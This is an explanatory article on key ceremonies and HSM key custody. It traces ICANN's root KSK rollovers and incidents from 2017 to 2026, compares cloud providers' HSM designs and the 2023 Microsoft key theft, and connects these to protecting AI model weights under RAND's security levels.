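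The revised script, CCAT's *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook*, allows only one stick in the laptop at a time. After each change, the laptop displays the stick's serial number. The operator reads it aloud, the witness compares it with a paper record character by character, and both confirm the match before the next command. This check is essential because the laptop fills in many later commands with the serial number of whichever stick is plugged in, so if the operator and witness accept the wrong stick, the software will not reject it. The team also regrouped the steps so that the operator changes sticks twice instead of seven times.

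PTI's administrator reads digests aloud, but in Cologne participants may read only serial numbers aloud. The team worried that phones, watches or voice assistants in the room might pick up a PIN. It also forbids reading out the root certificate's digest, partly for fear that an attacker could use it to substitute another certificate. That reason is weak, because knowing a digest doesn't help anyone make a different certificate that matches it. Two better reasons in the playbook are that comparing the screen with the paper by eye is a more direct check, and that people who never read values from the PIN sheet aloud are less likely to blurt out a PIN.

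The playbook is also unusually clear about when to stop or start over. If something fails before the two people initialise the first stick, they switch off and come back another day. If something fails later, they may wipe a stick and start again, but only if the witness agrees and they write down what happened. If a stranger walks in or an unauthorised USB device appears, they must treat both HSMs as compromised and start over with new ones.

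The script's storage rules are weaker. The stick holding the root key goes into an envelope with its PIN, so the PIN offers no protection against someone who takes the envelope. The script also has no step for backing up the root key, so if the stick fails, the observatory will need a new root.

### Who has to be convinced

Certificate authority ceremonies are less public than ICANN's, and the difference is probably mostly due to whom each has to convince. A certificate authority mainly has to convince a few browser makers, whose specialists can read an auditor's report and ask for more, while ICANN has to convince resolver operators all over the world. The Baseline Requirements let an authority film a ceremony instead of having an auditor there, but they don't require it to publish the film, and authorities seldom do.

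Holding ceremonies in private lets the authority keep its vault's layout and its credential holders' faces secret, and schedule work without depending on volunteers' availability. DigiCert created or revoked intermediates on four separate days between 16 and 22 July 2020. PTI would struggle to bring three Crypto Officers from different countries together that often.

The people who control a certificate authority's key usually all work for the same employer. VeriSign planned in 1997 to give outsiders some shares of its top root key, but the Baseline Requirements mandate only trustworthy staff in trusted roles. A manager who wanted to misuse the key could give orders to all of them, and the auditor who watched its creation would no longer be there. By contrast, PTI's managers would need three outsiders present each time they used the KSK, or would have to break open the outsiders' boxes.

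Certificate authorities also face public scrutiny, but it starts after the ceremony. Within days of IdenTrust's first notice, outsiders had asked whether browsers trusted the key in the stray certificate, added the certificate to a public search site and argued over which rules it broke. One of them, Martijn Katerbarg, later asked who had decided to start a second ceremony five minutes after the first went wrong. IdenTrust answered that the administrator and the witness had paused to discuss the error and agreed to proceed. The outsiders had to rely on IdenTrust's account, whereas anyone who doubts PTI's account of an exception can watch the film.

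## 2017 to 2026: key changes, a jammed safe, a pandemic and discontinued hardware

PTI can't fix a KSK problem as quickly as Let's Encrypt reissued its cross-signs, because resolvers everywhere would first need a new trust anchor. Between 2017 and 2026, PTI and ICANN dealt with confusing measurements, a broken lock, a pandemic, the death of a key share holder and the end of a product line. Nobody has reported a theft or misuse of the KSK in that time. The danger was nearly always that PTI couldn't sign, or that resolvers wouldn't accept its signatures.

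### The first rollover, a year late

Most resolvers can learn a new trust anchor automatically under the RFC 5011 standard. PTI adds the new KSK to the root's key set, which the old KSK still signs. A resolver that finds the new key there starts a timer, and begins to trust the key if it is still there 30 days later with a valid signature. The wait limits what someone could do with a stolen KSK. The thief could sign a key set that included their own key, but would have to keep presenting it to the resolver for a month, during which PTI might notice and revoke the old KSK.

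PTI generated KSK-2017 in October 2016 and published it in the root zone in July 2017. ICANN planned to start signing with it on 11 October 2017, which gave resolvers three months to learn the new key. During those months Verisign and ICANN began to study a new source of data, trust anchor signals. A resolver that sends these signals occasionally asks the root servers for a name such as _ta-4a5c-4f66, which lists the keys it trusts. 4a5c stands for the original key, KSK-2010, and 4f66 for KSK-2017. A resolver that listed only 4a5c would fail soon after the change.

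Some resolvers seemed to list only the old key, but the signals were hard to interpret. Wessels and Arends (2026), of Verisign and ICANN, recall that the signals came from a fairly small number of resolvers. Some resolvers listed keys that had never belonged to the root. Others appeared to have the new key one day and lack it the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers who had not added the new key to their programs, and operators whose resolvers seemed to lack it.

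The rollover took place on 11 October 2018. Resolvers may keep a copy of the root's key set for 48 hours, so they did not all switch at once. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) reproduces a graph of the old signature gradually disappearing from resolvers over two days. According to APNIC Labs, ICANN had heard of outages at only two internet providers. Wessels and Arends think the few disruptions were avoidable and found no sign that the mechanism itself had failed.

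It is hard to say how much the postponement helped. The extra year gave people time to fix some software that would have failed, but since many of the signals were false alarms, the original date might also have passed without serious problems. A failure would have affected only a minority of users, because most people's resolvers did not check signatures. *That KSK Roll* (2018), a presentation from the week before the change, put the share of users whose resolvers did check them at 16%.

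PTI revoked KSK-2010 in January 2019 and removed it from the root zone that March. It then deleted the private key at one site in May and at the other in August, and destroyed four old HSMs that had held it.

### A safe that would not open

PTI planned ceremony 40 for Wednesday 12 February 2020 at its western site, in El Segundo, California. During maintenance the day before, staff found that the lock on one of the two safes had failed. A locksmith had to drill the safe open. The ceremony took place on Sunday 16 February, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, which lists every ceremony and its agenda.

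Having a second controller for the safe didn't help because the lock itself was broken, and the spare day after each ceremony was not enough. There was still plenty of time, since PTI's deadline for the ceremony was 28 February and Verisign already had signatures that were valid until 11 April. If the drilling had failed, PTI could have used the eastern site in Culpeper, which has its own HSMs and credentials, but three of that site's officers would have had to travel there at short notice.

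The repair also required letting someone with a drill into the safe room. The practice statement that Ljunggren and colleagues first drafted lets contractors who haven't passed the background checks enter if trusted staff escort and supervise them throughout. Participants could use the numbered bags inside the safe to check afterwards that nobody had touched the contents.

### Three quarters in one ceremony

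Two months later, the officers could not travel because of the pandemic. PTI moved ceremony 41 from Culpeper to El Segundo, near its Los Angeles offices, and held it on 23 April 2020 with a small group of staff. Crypto Officers for the western site sent their deposit-box keys by courier in tamper-evident bags. They watched over a video link while staff opened the boxes and used the credentials on their behalf.

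This kept the root signed, but it removed the main protection against misuse by ICANN itself. For a time, ICANN's staff had the HSMs, the officers' keys, the guard keys and the combinations to both safes, and the PIN was public anyway. The officers could still refuse to send their keys, check on screen that the bags had arrived intact, and object if something looked wrong. But they could not handle the bags or physically stop anyone, so they were much like any other viewer, except that they knew the procedure well.

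The "Variances" clause of the current practice statement covers such situations. After PTI declares a disaster, it may depart from its usual controls as far as needed to keep signing. It must keep a proper record of who had custody of what, restrict sensitive work to trusted people, get its management's consent, and document and announce the changes. The clause doesn't require the officers' consent, though PTI had it in practice in April 2020, because the officers chose to send their keys.

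PTI also wanted to avoid repeating this every three months, so it signed key sets for three quarters at once, 27 instead of nine. The last signature was valid until 12 April 2021, 354 days after the ceremony, compared with 151 days for the last signature from ceremony 63. Verisign had to generate the ZSKs for all three quarters in advance, so some existed for most of a year before it used them.

The practice statement normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency, PTI may make them if Verisign and the top managers of both organisations agree, but it must withhold them until they are within 180 days of expiring. Under that rule, PTI could have released the last batch from 14 October 2020, and it did so on 16 November.

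Ceremony 42, in February 2021, produced signatures for three more quarters. The next ceremony was in October, so three ceremonies had covered seven quarters. According to Wessels and Arends, normal attendance did not resume until 2022.

The auditors seem to have accepted all this. In June 2026, IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit of the KSK without an exception, a run that includes the pandemic years. Auditors check whether PTI followed its own rules, which now allow departures from normal practice, so PTI could get a clean audit even for a year in which the outsiders took part only by video.

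### Six shares out of seven

Dan Kaminsky, one of the seven share holders, died on 23 April 2021, a year after ceremony 41. His death did not affect routine signing, because share holders are needed only to restore a backup. But to rebuild the storage master key, PTI would have needed five of the remaining six holders at a time when travel was difficult.

If each remaining share had an independent 5% chance of being lost, there was a 3.3% chance of losing at least two, which would have made recovery impossible. With all seven shares, the chance of losing the ability to recover would have been about 0.4%. The death of one holder therefore made this failure roughly nine times as likely, though PTI would have needed the shares only if it had lost every HSM containing the storage master key.

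The list of ceremonies doesn't name the people PTI replaced, and an entry for May 2022 mentions two new volunteers without giving their roles. PTI replaced two share holders and issued new cards on 25 April 2024, so it must have had seven working shares again by then, three years after Kaminsky's death. Replacing one person can take this long because all the holders have to attend when PTI issues new shares.

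### The key that PTI never used

ICANN had hoped to change the KSK every three years after 2018, but the pandemic disrupted this plan. PTI did not generate the next key, KSK-2023, until ceremony 49 on 27 April 2023. It loaded the key into the modules at the other site that July.

PTI then abandoned KSK-2023. Wessels and Arends explain that its Keyper HSMs, the model PTI had used from the start, had reached the end of the manufacturer's support. A new KSK has to wait about two years before it signs anything and then serve for at least three more, so KSK-2023 would have outlasted its hardware.

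KSK-2023 was not moved to the new Thales Lunas because Keypers and Lunas protect their backups in incompatible ways. The Keyper uses a storage master key, and the Luna uses its domain key. Transferring a key between them would probably have required somebody to handle it outside this protection, even if only briefly. Protecting the key from theft in this way therefore also makes it hard for the owner to change manufacturers.

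Resolvers had not started adding KSK-2023 to their trust anchors, so PTI could drop it without breaking anything, though the false start wasted two ceremonies' work and delayed the key change by a year. At ceremony 53, on 26 April 2024, PTI brought in the first Lunas and generated KSK-2024 in them. It loaded the key into the western site's Lunas in July.

PTI could not retire the Keypers yet because they held KSK-2017, which was still signing the root. It seems to have prepared for this, as its agendas show two more modules for each site between February 2023 and February 2024. These must have been Keypers, since the Lunas came later. In April and August 2026, PTI destroyed the four next-oldest modules, leaving two Keypers at each site. These have to last until PTI has finished with KSK-2017, and no replacements are available.

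Because of these delays, KSK-2017 signed the root for eight years, although PTI's practice statement calls for a rollover after five years of operation. KSK-2010 had also signed for eight years.

### The second rollover, in October 2026

PTI published KSK-2024 on IANA's website in July 2024 and in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers then had 21 months to add it to their trusted keys before it began to sign, compared with the three months ICANN had planned in 2017. The long wait lets operators who don't use RFC 5011 get the key through ordinary software updates. IANA also points out that if PTI had to replace the current KSK quickly, it could switch early to a key that most resolvers already trusted.

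PTI also prepared for failure with alternative key sets like those it signed at ceremony 63. If large networks had failed on 11 October, Verisign could have gone back to a key set signed by KSK-2017. Resolvers that had accepted the new key would have kept working, since they trusted both keys.

These spare signatures drew criticism when ICANN consulted the public about its next rollover. Michael StJohns, who wrote RFC 5011, warned that somebody might replay an old key set after PTI had switched to a new one. Another commenter called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), which summarizes the comments and replies to them, says that PTI already works this way and has controls for it, but doesn't describe the controls. The risk is probably small, because each signature is valid for only 21 days and a thief who wanted to forge DNS records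 would also need a ZSK. However, a replayed key set could temporarily hide a revocation from a resolver.

The trust anchor signals looked encouraging about resolvers' readiness. About 90% of the resolvers that sent them had learned KSK-2024 by March 2025, and Wessels and Arends reported more than 95% in July 2026. But many resolvers send no signals, and the percentages count those that do equally, whether they serve one laptop or millions of people.

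Huston (2026), in *Rolling the Root Key*, tried to count users instead. APNIC, where he works, places advertisements that make people's browsers look up test names. Under a standard called the key sentinel, a resolver answers some of these names differently depending on which keys it trusts. The test for KSK-2024 works like this:

| Resolver | "KSK-2024 is a trust anchor" | "KSK-2024 is not a trust anchor" | Name with a bad signature |
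|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts KSK-2024 | Answer | Error | Error |
| Checks signatures but lacks KSK-2024 | Error | Answer | Error |
| Checks signatures but doesn't support the test | Answer | Answer | Error |
| Doesn't check signatures | Answer | Answer | Answer |

In April 2026 Huston asked just the first of the two questions about the new key, KSK-2024, and found that only 17% of the users whose resolvers check signatures appeared to have it. When he added the second question, that figure fell to 12%, and 7% gave a clear sign of lacking the key. Some of the rest gave contradictory answers.

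Huston did not believe the results. The test relies on an error message that also prompts a device to try another resolver, and many people have more than one. If the first resolver supports the test and the second doesn't, the browser gets an answer instead of an error. Huston also thinks the extra question made more browsers stop before finishing.

The outcome fits the signals better. If 7% of these users had depended on resolvers without the key, millions of people would have lost access to websites within two days of the change. According to JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the rollover had gone as planned. It had received reports of affected systems and was investigating whether the rollover was the cause.

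Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article from that week, describes two such reports. An administrator wrote that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so email had piled up since Sunday. The owner of an ASUS router found that its software contained only the old key. Nobody had reported a problem on the main mailing list for DNS operators by Tuesday morning, but resolvers could still use the old key set until about then, and Google's public resolver was doing so on Monday.

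### Revocation, and a new kind of signature

PTI can still go back to KSK-2017 until 11 January 2027, when it plans to publish the key marked as revoked, so that resolvers stop trusting it. KSK-2017 has to sign its own revocation, so PTI needed it once more for the key sets prepared in November 2026. PTI plans to remove the key from the root zone on 22 March and to begin destroying the private half on 29 April.

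When PTI last revoked a key, KSK-2010 in 2019, the signals first suggested that resolvers had stopped relying on it, but query traffic then unexpectedly and gradually rose again, according to ICANN. About 3.5% of the resolvers that send signals still listed KSK-2010 in 2026. Huston suggests that the old key may remain in operating system packages.

PTI plans to generate KSK-2027 and bring in six more HSMs on 30 April 2027. The new key will use ECDSA instead of RSA. ECDSA is now the recommended algorithm for DNSSEC, all the major resolver programs support it, and its signatures are much shorter than RSA's. The root's signature algorithm has never changed before, and a 2021 review of ICANN's security recommended having a plan for such a change. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* sets out a change lasting from 2027 to 2030.

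Resolvers need time to obtain the new key, so for almost two years Verisign would sign every record with both algorithms, which makes DNS answers longer. If an answer exceeds 1,232 bytes, the server may have to cut it short and make the resolver repeat the query over a slower connection. An RSA signature from the present 2,048-bit ZSK takes up 256 bytes, and an ECDSA signature takes up 64. ICANN therefore wants to shorten the RSA key to 1,536 bits, which reduces its signatures to 192 bytes. Together, the two signatures would then take up 256 bytes, the same as the single one today.

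Several commenters objected that the shorter key would be weaker, estimating that its strength would fall from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each bit doubles the work of breaking the key, so this would make an attack at least 65,000 times easier, and perhaps 4 million times. ICANN replied that each ZSK is exposed for only about 110 days, too short for anyone to break it with current methods. ICANN's security advisory committee agreed, but also asked for an independent estimate of what an attack would cost. The request seems sensible, because ICANN's argument depends on attackers making no large improvement before about 2030.

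StJohns and others preferred to change the ZSK to ECDSA first, which would make the shorter RSA key unnecessary. ICANN rejected this because it would break the DNSSEC rules on mixing algorithms. Most current resolvers would probably tolerate the breach, but ICANN did not want to rely on that for the root.

Another dispute concerned Verisign's plan to publish ECDSA signatures a quarter before the matching keys, even though nobody can check a signature without its key. The reason is again caching. Suppose a resolver has an old record that carries only an RSA signature, and then sees that the root also has an ECDSA key. A strict resolver might expect both signatures and reject the record. Publishing the signatures first gives them time to reach every cache. ICANN admitted that this doesn't take a full quarter, but all its ceremonies and changes follow the quarterly schedule.

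ICANN decided in May 2026 to go ahead with the plan unchanged, but promised to publish criteria for delaying or extending a phase after the advisory committee pointed out that none existed. ICANN also regretted that few people who write or run resolvers had commented, since they would have to deal with any failures.

A large quantum computer could break both ECDSA and RSA, so switching to ECDSA would not protect the root against one. Huston notes that most DNSSEC keys are used for no more than a year or two, so their owners can wait for better algorithms. The KSK stays in use longer. If KSK-2027 replaces KSK-2024 around 2029 and serves for eight years like its predecessors, PTI will still be using it in the late 2030s.

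### Plans for losing the key, or losing control of it

Both rollovers gave resolvers more than a year to learn the new key. In an emergency they would get about a month.

If every HSM and backup failed, PTI would discover this no later than the next ceremony. The practice statement then sets out these steps:

1. PTI generates a new KSK at that ceremony or at another within 48 hours. If it can't hold a ceremony in time, it generates an interim KSK and publishes it as a trust anchor within the same 48 hours.
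2. Resolver operators get at least 30 days' notice to install the new trust anchor. Meanwhile Verisign uses the signatures it already has.
3. PTI signs the root's key set with the new KSK. Resolvers that lack it stop working.
4. The old KSK stays in the key set for one ten-day slot. In the next slot PTI marks it as revoked, and then removes it.

A ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, so 2 days plus 30 days leaves one day to spare. In practice there would be a little longer, because the last signatures remain valid for about ten days into the new quarter and PTI usually holds its ceremonies well before the deadline.

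The bigger difficulty is that resolvers couldn't use RFC 5011 to learn the new key automatically. The old key has to sign the new one, and PTI would no longer have the old key. Every operator would have to install the new trust anchor by hand or through a software update. The fourth step also seems unworkable, since a lost key can't sign its own revocation.

If somebody stole the KSK, PTI would still have a copy and could use it to introduce a replacement, but the thief could sign with it too. Keeping the stolen key in service while resolvers learned the new one would give the thief more time. Dropping it at once would cut off everyone who had not updated. The practice statement doesn't specify which PTI should do. PTI's security staff would assess the situation and propose a plan, and the managers responsible for the KSK would approve it. PTI must be able to publish an interim trust anchor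 within 48 hours here too. "In favorable circumstances", resolvers could then move automatically to a permanent key from a proper ceremony.

A standby key makes both emergencies much less serious. From February 2025, most resolvers trusted KSK-2024 as well as KSK-2017, and the two keys were in different makes of HSM, so a fault in one make would probably have affected only one key. PTI will revoke KSK-2017 in January 2027, and ICANN's timetable suggests that KSK-2027 won't appear in the root zone until around the beginning of 2028, so the root will have no standby key for about a year.

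If a building is damaged, the plan is to use the second site. PTI aims to restore essential functions within 48 hours and everything else within a week.

### Which reserves PTI used

| Event | What it put at risk | What PTI relied on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful signals, 2017 | Resolvers accepting the root's signatures | The old KSK | A year's delay |
| Broken lock, 2020 | The next quarter's signatures | Time before the deadline | Four days' delay |
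| Pandemic, 2020–2021 | Access to the HSMs | The second site, signatures made ahead, and relaxed rules | Outsiders absent from the room |
| Kaminsky's death, 2021 | Recovery from backup | Shares above the threshold | Less protection against further losses |
| End of the Keyper line | A safe home for the next KSK | The old KSK and spare Keypers | KSK-2023 and a year |
| Old software, 2026 | Name lookups on some networks | Long advance publication | Local outages |

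Time was PTI's most useful reserve. PTI could usually respond to a problem by waiting, because Verisign always has weeks of signatures ready to use and the old KSK keeps working. The second site helped in April 2020, when PTI could move ceremony 41 from Culpeper to El Segundo, near its own offices. But the officers still did not attend in person, and the second site did not help with the discontinued HSMs, because both sites used the same model.

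None of these events gave an outsider the KSK, but PTI sometimes weakened secrecy to protect availability. In 2020 it held signatures that would be valid far into the future, and its own staff had the officers' keys. Both decisions were reasonable, since an unsigned root would certainly have caused harm and misuse by several employees on camera was unlikely. But they left the KSK least protected when PTI was under the most pressure.

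The record may also be one-sided, because a jammed safe or a failed resolver is obvious within hours, while someone who copied the KSK and saved it for later would cause no outage. Sixteen years without a known theft are encouraging, but they are much better evidence that PTI can keep signing than that no one else has a copy of the key.

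## 2016 to 2026: decryption keys in constant use

PTI can leave the KSK in a safe for months because the signatures made in one afternoon cover a whole quarter. A cloud company that stores encrypted data may have to decrypt some of it for a customer at any moment. So a small group sets up the HSMs in advance and agrees on who may use the keys and on what conditions. The HSMs then carry out every request that meets those conditions.

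This gives the group a narrower role than PTI's Crypto Officers, who have to be present whenever the KSK signs. The group controls changes to the rules, and perhaps the recovery of a lost key, but a thief whose request meets the conditions does not need the group's approval. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon have published descriptions of such systems, which differ mainly in who can change the rules or recover the key once the system is running.

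### Apple puts its smartcards in a blender

iCloud Keychain stores people's passwords and copies them between their Apple devices. Someone who loses every device needs another way to get the passwords back, so Apple keeps an escrow record for each user, an encrypted package that a new device needs to unlock the keychain. Clusters of HSMs hold the keys to these records.

Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes how a user recovers a keychain. The user signs in, answers a text message sent to their registered phone number and enters a security code. The device proves to the HSMs that the user knows the code, without sending the code. Each HSM in the cluster separately checks that the user has attempts left. If a majority confirm this, the cluster decrypts the record and sends it to the device. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record.

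If the code is six random digits, an attacker with ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right. Without the limit, a computer could try all million codes. The vote helps to protect the counter that enforces this limit. In a cluster of five HSMs, someone who reset the counter in two of them would still lose the vote.

Anyone who could load new firmware into the HSMs could remove the limit, so Apple destroyed the administrative cards that permit such changes. According to CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (2016), Apple ran them through a blender. A court therefore can't order Apple to use them. Americans were arguing at the time about whether technology companies should keep a way for the police to read encrypted data, and the article considers an alternative in which Apple's chief executive would keep one copy of the cards in his safe and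 the director of the FBI would keep another.

Under this design, Apple can't recover from some kinds of failure. If anyone tries to alter the firmware or extract the private key, the cluster deletes the key, and every user it served loses their escrow record. Apple can tolerate this because most of those users still have their passwords on a device and can enrol again. To fix a bug in the firmware, it would presumably have to build a new cluster and move everyone to it. Outsiders also have to trust Apple that no other copies of the cards existed, because even a film of the blender would show only what happened to the cards put into it.

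### A quorum that the customer keeps

Microsoft rents HSMs to businesses as Azure Managed HSM. Customers want to be able to recover their keys if a data centre burns down, but they may not want Microsoft's staff to be able to do so. The solution is a "security domain", an encrypted file from which the customer can recreate the HSM. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* explains that a quorum of the customer's key holders must open this file, so no Microsoft operator can recover the HSM alone.

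To set this up, the customer generates at least three RSA key pairs, uploads the public keys, chooses how many of the private keys a recovery will need, and downloads the file. Microsoft recommends generating the pairs on a computer that isn't connected to a network, or in an HSM on the customer's premises. A company could do this in a key ceremony much like the ones certificate authorities hold, with a script and a witness, but the software doesn't check that a witness was present.

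To begin recovery, the customer puts a new, empty HSM into recovery mode instead of initialising it as usual. The HSM produces an exchange key, a public key whose private half stays inside it. The holders use their private keys to decrypt the security domain and encrypt it again for the new HSM, which can then load a backup of the old one's keys.

The choice of threshold matters here as much as it did for PTI's share holders. Suppose each of three holders has an independent 5% chance of losing their key. If any two can recover the HSM, the chance that too few keys remain is 0.7%. If the customer cautiously requires all three, that chance rises to 14%. A customer who has too few keys and also loses the HSM may never be able to read the data again.

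Everyday decryption doesn't involve the quorum. Instead, the customer assigns accounts roles that permit particular operations. When somebody creates a managed HSM, Microsoft authorises only that person's account, which can do everything. An intruder who took over that account, perhaps through the administrator's laptop, could use the HSM to decrypt anything without involving a key holder, even if the company had held a careful ceremony for its security domain.

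Azure customers can obtain cryptographic proof that a key was created inside certified hardware and is used there, which film of a ceremony can't provide. The proof is a signature made by the hardware, so customers still have to trust the manufacturer.

### Operators who sign instead of meeting

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a shared key service called KMS. Its HSMs, servers and human operators in each region form a "domain", and every operator carries a hardware token containing a private key. To change one of the HSMs' important protections, an operator writes the command and signs it with the token, and a colleague signs the same command. The HSM then checks both signatures against its list of operators and checks whether the signers are sufficient to authorize that command.

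AWS's *Internal communication security* illustrates the rule with a command that needs two people from one role, but doesn't give the actual thresholds. AWS (2016) had a section on quorum-signed commands in its paper on how the service worked, so the idea is at least ten years old.

These operators don't have to be in the same room, and the HSM enforces the threshold, so drilling open a deposit box wouldn't get around it. But an operator who signs at a desk sees only their own screen, whereas everyone at a PTI ceremony watches the same one. If malicious software displayed one command and sent another to the token, the operator might approve a change they had never seen.

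A server in the domain can pass customers' decryption requests to an HSM without an operator signing them. The server first identifies itself to the HSM and receives a temporary session key. Until that key expires, the HSM responds to the requests by returning decrypted data keys over the encrypted connection.

An HSM in this service keeps its sensitive keys only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs one gets none of those keys. PTI's HSMs, by contrast, have to retain the KSK through months in a safe. Like PTI, AWS guards against HSMs being swapped on the way from the factory. For its payment service, according to AWS's *Internal operations*, the manufacturer sends a list of serial numbers separately from the HSMs, and staff check the numbers at each step of the installation.

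Campagna, Cohen and colleagues, some of them AWS employees, produced a machine-checked proof that the protocol for managing domains is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions, which no number of witnesses could provide. But the proof covers only the protocol for the top-level keys. If a customer gives the wrong program permission to decrypt, the HSMs will still carry out that program's requests.

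| System | What people decide together | What machines check each time | What a thief would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCloud Keychain | Nothing, now that the cards are gone | Security code and number of attempts | The user's account, phone number and code |
| Azure Managed HSM | Recovery of the HSM | The account's role | An authorised account |
| AWS KMS | Changes to the HSMs' protections | The session and the customer's permissions | An authorised account |

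HSMs are probably fast enough for an AI developer to work this way. If 10,000 servers each loaded a model 20 times a day, the HSMs would have to decrypt two or three data keys per second. Microsoft runs a far busier key service on specially engineered HSMs and describes it as the highest-throughput cryptographic workload ever on Azure. The main difficulty is detecting a thief's single request among 200,000 legitimate ones a day.

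### A signing key from 2016

Microsoft protected one of its own most powerful keys much less well than its customers can now protect theirs in a managed HSM. The theft of that key became public in July 2023. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated serious breaches.

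When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail server accepts the token as proof of who they are. In May 2023 a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging these tokens with a signing key Microsoft had made in 2016. The Board describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

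The key should have been useless by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them after this process contributed to a major outage that year. No alarm warned anyone that an old key was still valid. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open corporate and government mailboxes too.

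PTI also gave up some security for availability when it produced signatures in advance during the pandemic, but those signatures had expiry dates. Microsoft set no end date for its pause, and the 2016 key stayed valid for two more years.

How the group got the key was still unknown when the Board finished its work in March 2024. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, ranging from a secret quantum computer to an insider who copied the key while Microsoft was creating it. The witnesses at a key ceremony are there to prevent that kind of copying.

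In September 2023 Microsoft announced a more likely explanation, that a signing program had crashed in 2021 and saved the contents of its memory, including the key, to a file. The file had then moved to the office network, where the group had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a file containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. Though unconfirmed, the theory is revealing because a crash can only expose a key that is in a program's ordinary memory, and HSMs are designed to keep keys out of that memory.

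Staff at the State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft. They had paid extra for detailed mail logs and written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The intruder's activity appeared in the logs because a forged token has to be sent to Microsoft's servers, whereas a thief can use a stolen decryption key on their own computer. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, any further attempt to use it could only come from the intruder, which helped investigators trace what the group had done.

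The Board recommended that cloud companies replace such keys automatically and often, perhaps every month, and limit what any one key can open. It also wanted them to log all access to private keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. It favoured storing keys in HSMs where feasible and, where an HSM can't handle the volume, in isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible.

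Replacing keys regularly does less to protect encrypted weights, because a thief who has copied both a checkpoint and its data key can still decrypt that copy after the developer has changed every key.

By September 2024, Microsoft had moved its token-signing keys into Azure Managed HSM, a product it sells to customers, which generated, stored and automatically replaced them, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). *Securing our future* (2025) reports that Microsoft had also moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that whoever runs the host computer can't read it. By November 2025, about 95% of the signing machines for business accounts had moved too.

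### Releasing a key only to approved software

Confidential machines can do more than hide their memory. They can also prove which software they are running, so that a key service can refuse every other machine. This is remote attestation, and a typical release of a data key goes like this:

1. As a server starts, its security hardware computes a digest of each piece of firmware and software before running it.
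2. The server asks for the data key. The key service replies with a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
3. The hardware makes a temporary key pair. It then signs a statement containing the digests, the random number and the temporary public key, using an identity key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The key service checks this signature and compares the digests with a list of approved software.
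5. If everything matches, the HSM decrypts the data key and immediately encrypts it again with the temporary public key. Only that server can read the result.

An intruder with a stolen password or a copy of a wrapped data key now gets nothing unless they can also run approved software on genuine hardware. The plain data key appears only in the server's protected memory.

Someone still has to decide what goes on the list. A person who could add an entry alone could approve a program that displays the data key, and the HSM would release the key to that program. So attestation moves the important human decision from the use of the key to the approval of software. A developer who updates its model-serving software every week has to make that decision 52 times a year, while PTI normally opens its safes for four ceremonies a year.

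The hardware has weaknesses too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, reviews the capabilities of current accelerators, the chips that run AI models. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory, rather than controlling that isolation themselves. Commercial products generally don't claim to withstand physical attacks on the chip. An attacker who could alter the chip during manufacture could build in a way around all of these protections.

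Approved programs can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one copies a block of weights into a buffer and another sends the buffer's contents out as results. Each is harmless in normal use, but a compromised server could run one after the other repeatedly to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible defences. The chip's firmware could enforce an approved sequence of tasks, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or the developer could merge the steps into larger programs and test those for leaks. The draft leaves open whether either defence would be practical for training and running large models.

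### From RAND's five levels to draft standards

Much of the vocabulary for protecting weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. It focused on weights because they combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model, and a thief who has them can run the model cheaply and without supervision. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

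Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights. It summarizes a RAND report co-written by the chief executive of Irregular, a security company. RAND also defined five security levels. Level 1 should stop opportunistic criminals, and Level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND observed that people use weights constantly but seldom need to read them freely. A researcher testing a model needs its answers and perhaps some internal measurements, so a developer can provide an interface that runs the model without letting anyone copy it. An HSM similarly lets people use a key without copying it. The comparison is limited, because an HSM holds a few thousand bytes in one sealed box, while a large model occupies the memory of many accelerators built for speed.

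Early public advice on the keys themselves was brief. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, government guidance for organisations that run AI systems, recommends encrypting weights in storage and keeping the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". That covers where to keep the keys, but deciding who may request decryption is harder.

More detailed work followed, mostly in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, proposed a national effort to reach the highest level. The task force behind the SL5 draft formed in March 2025 and wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels to the ideas behind a model, which they consider harder to protect than weights. A developer can gather weights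 on a few secured servers and encrypt them, but encryption cannot protect ideas that engineers remember.

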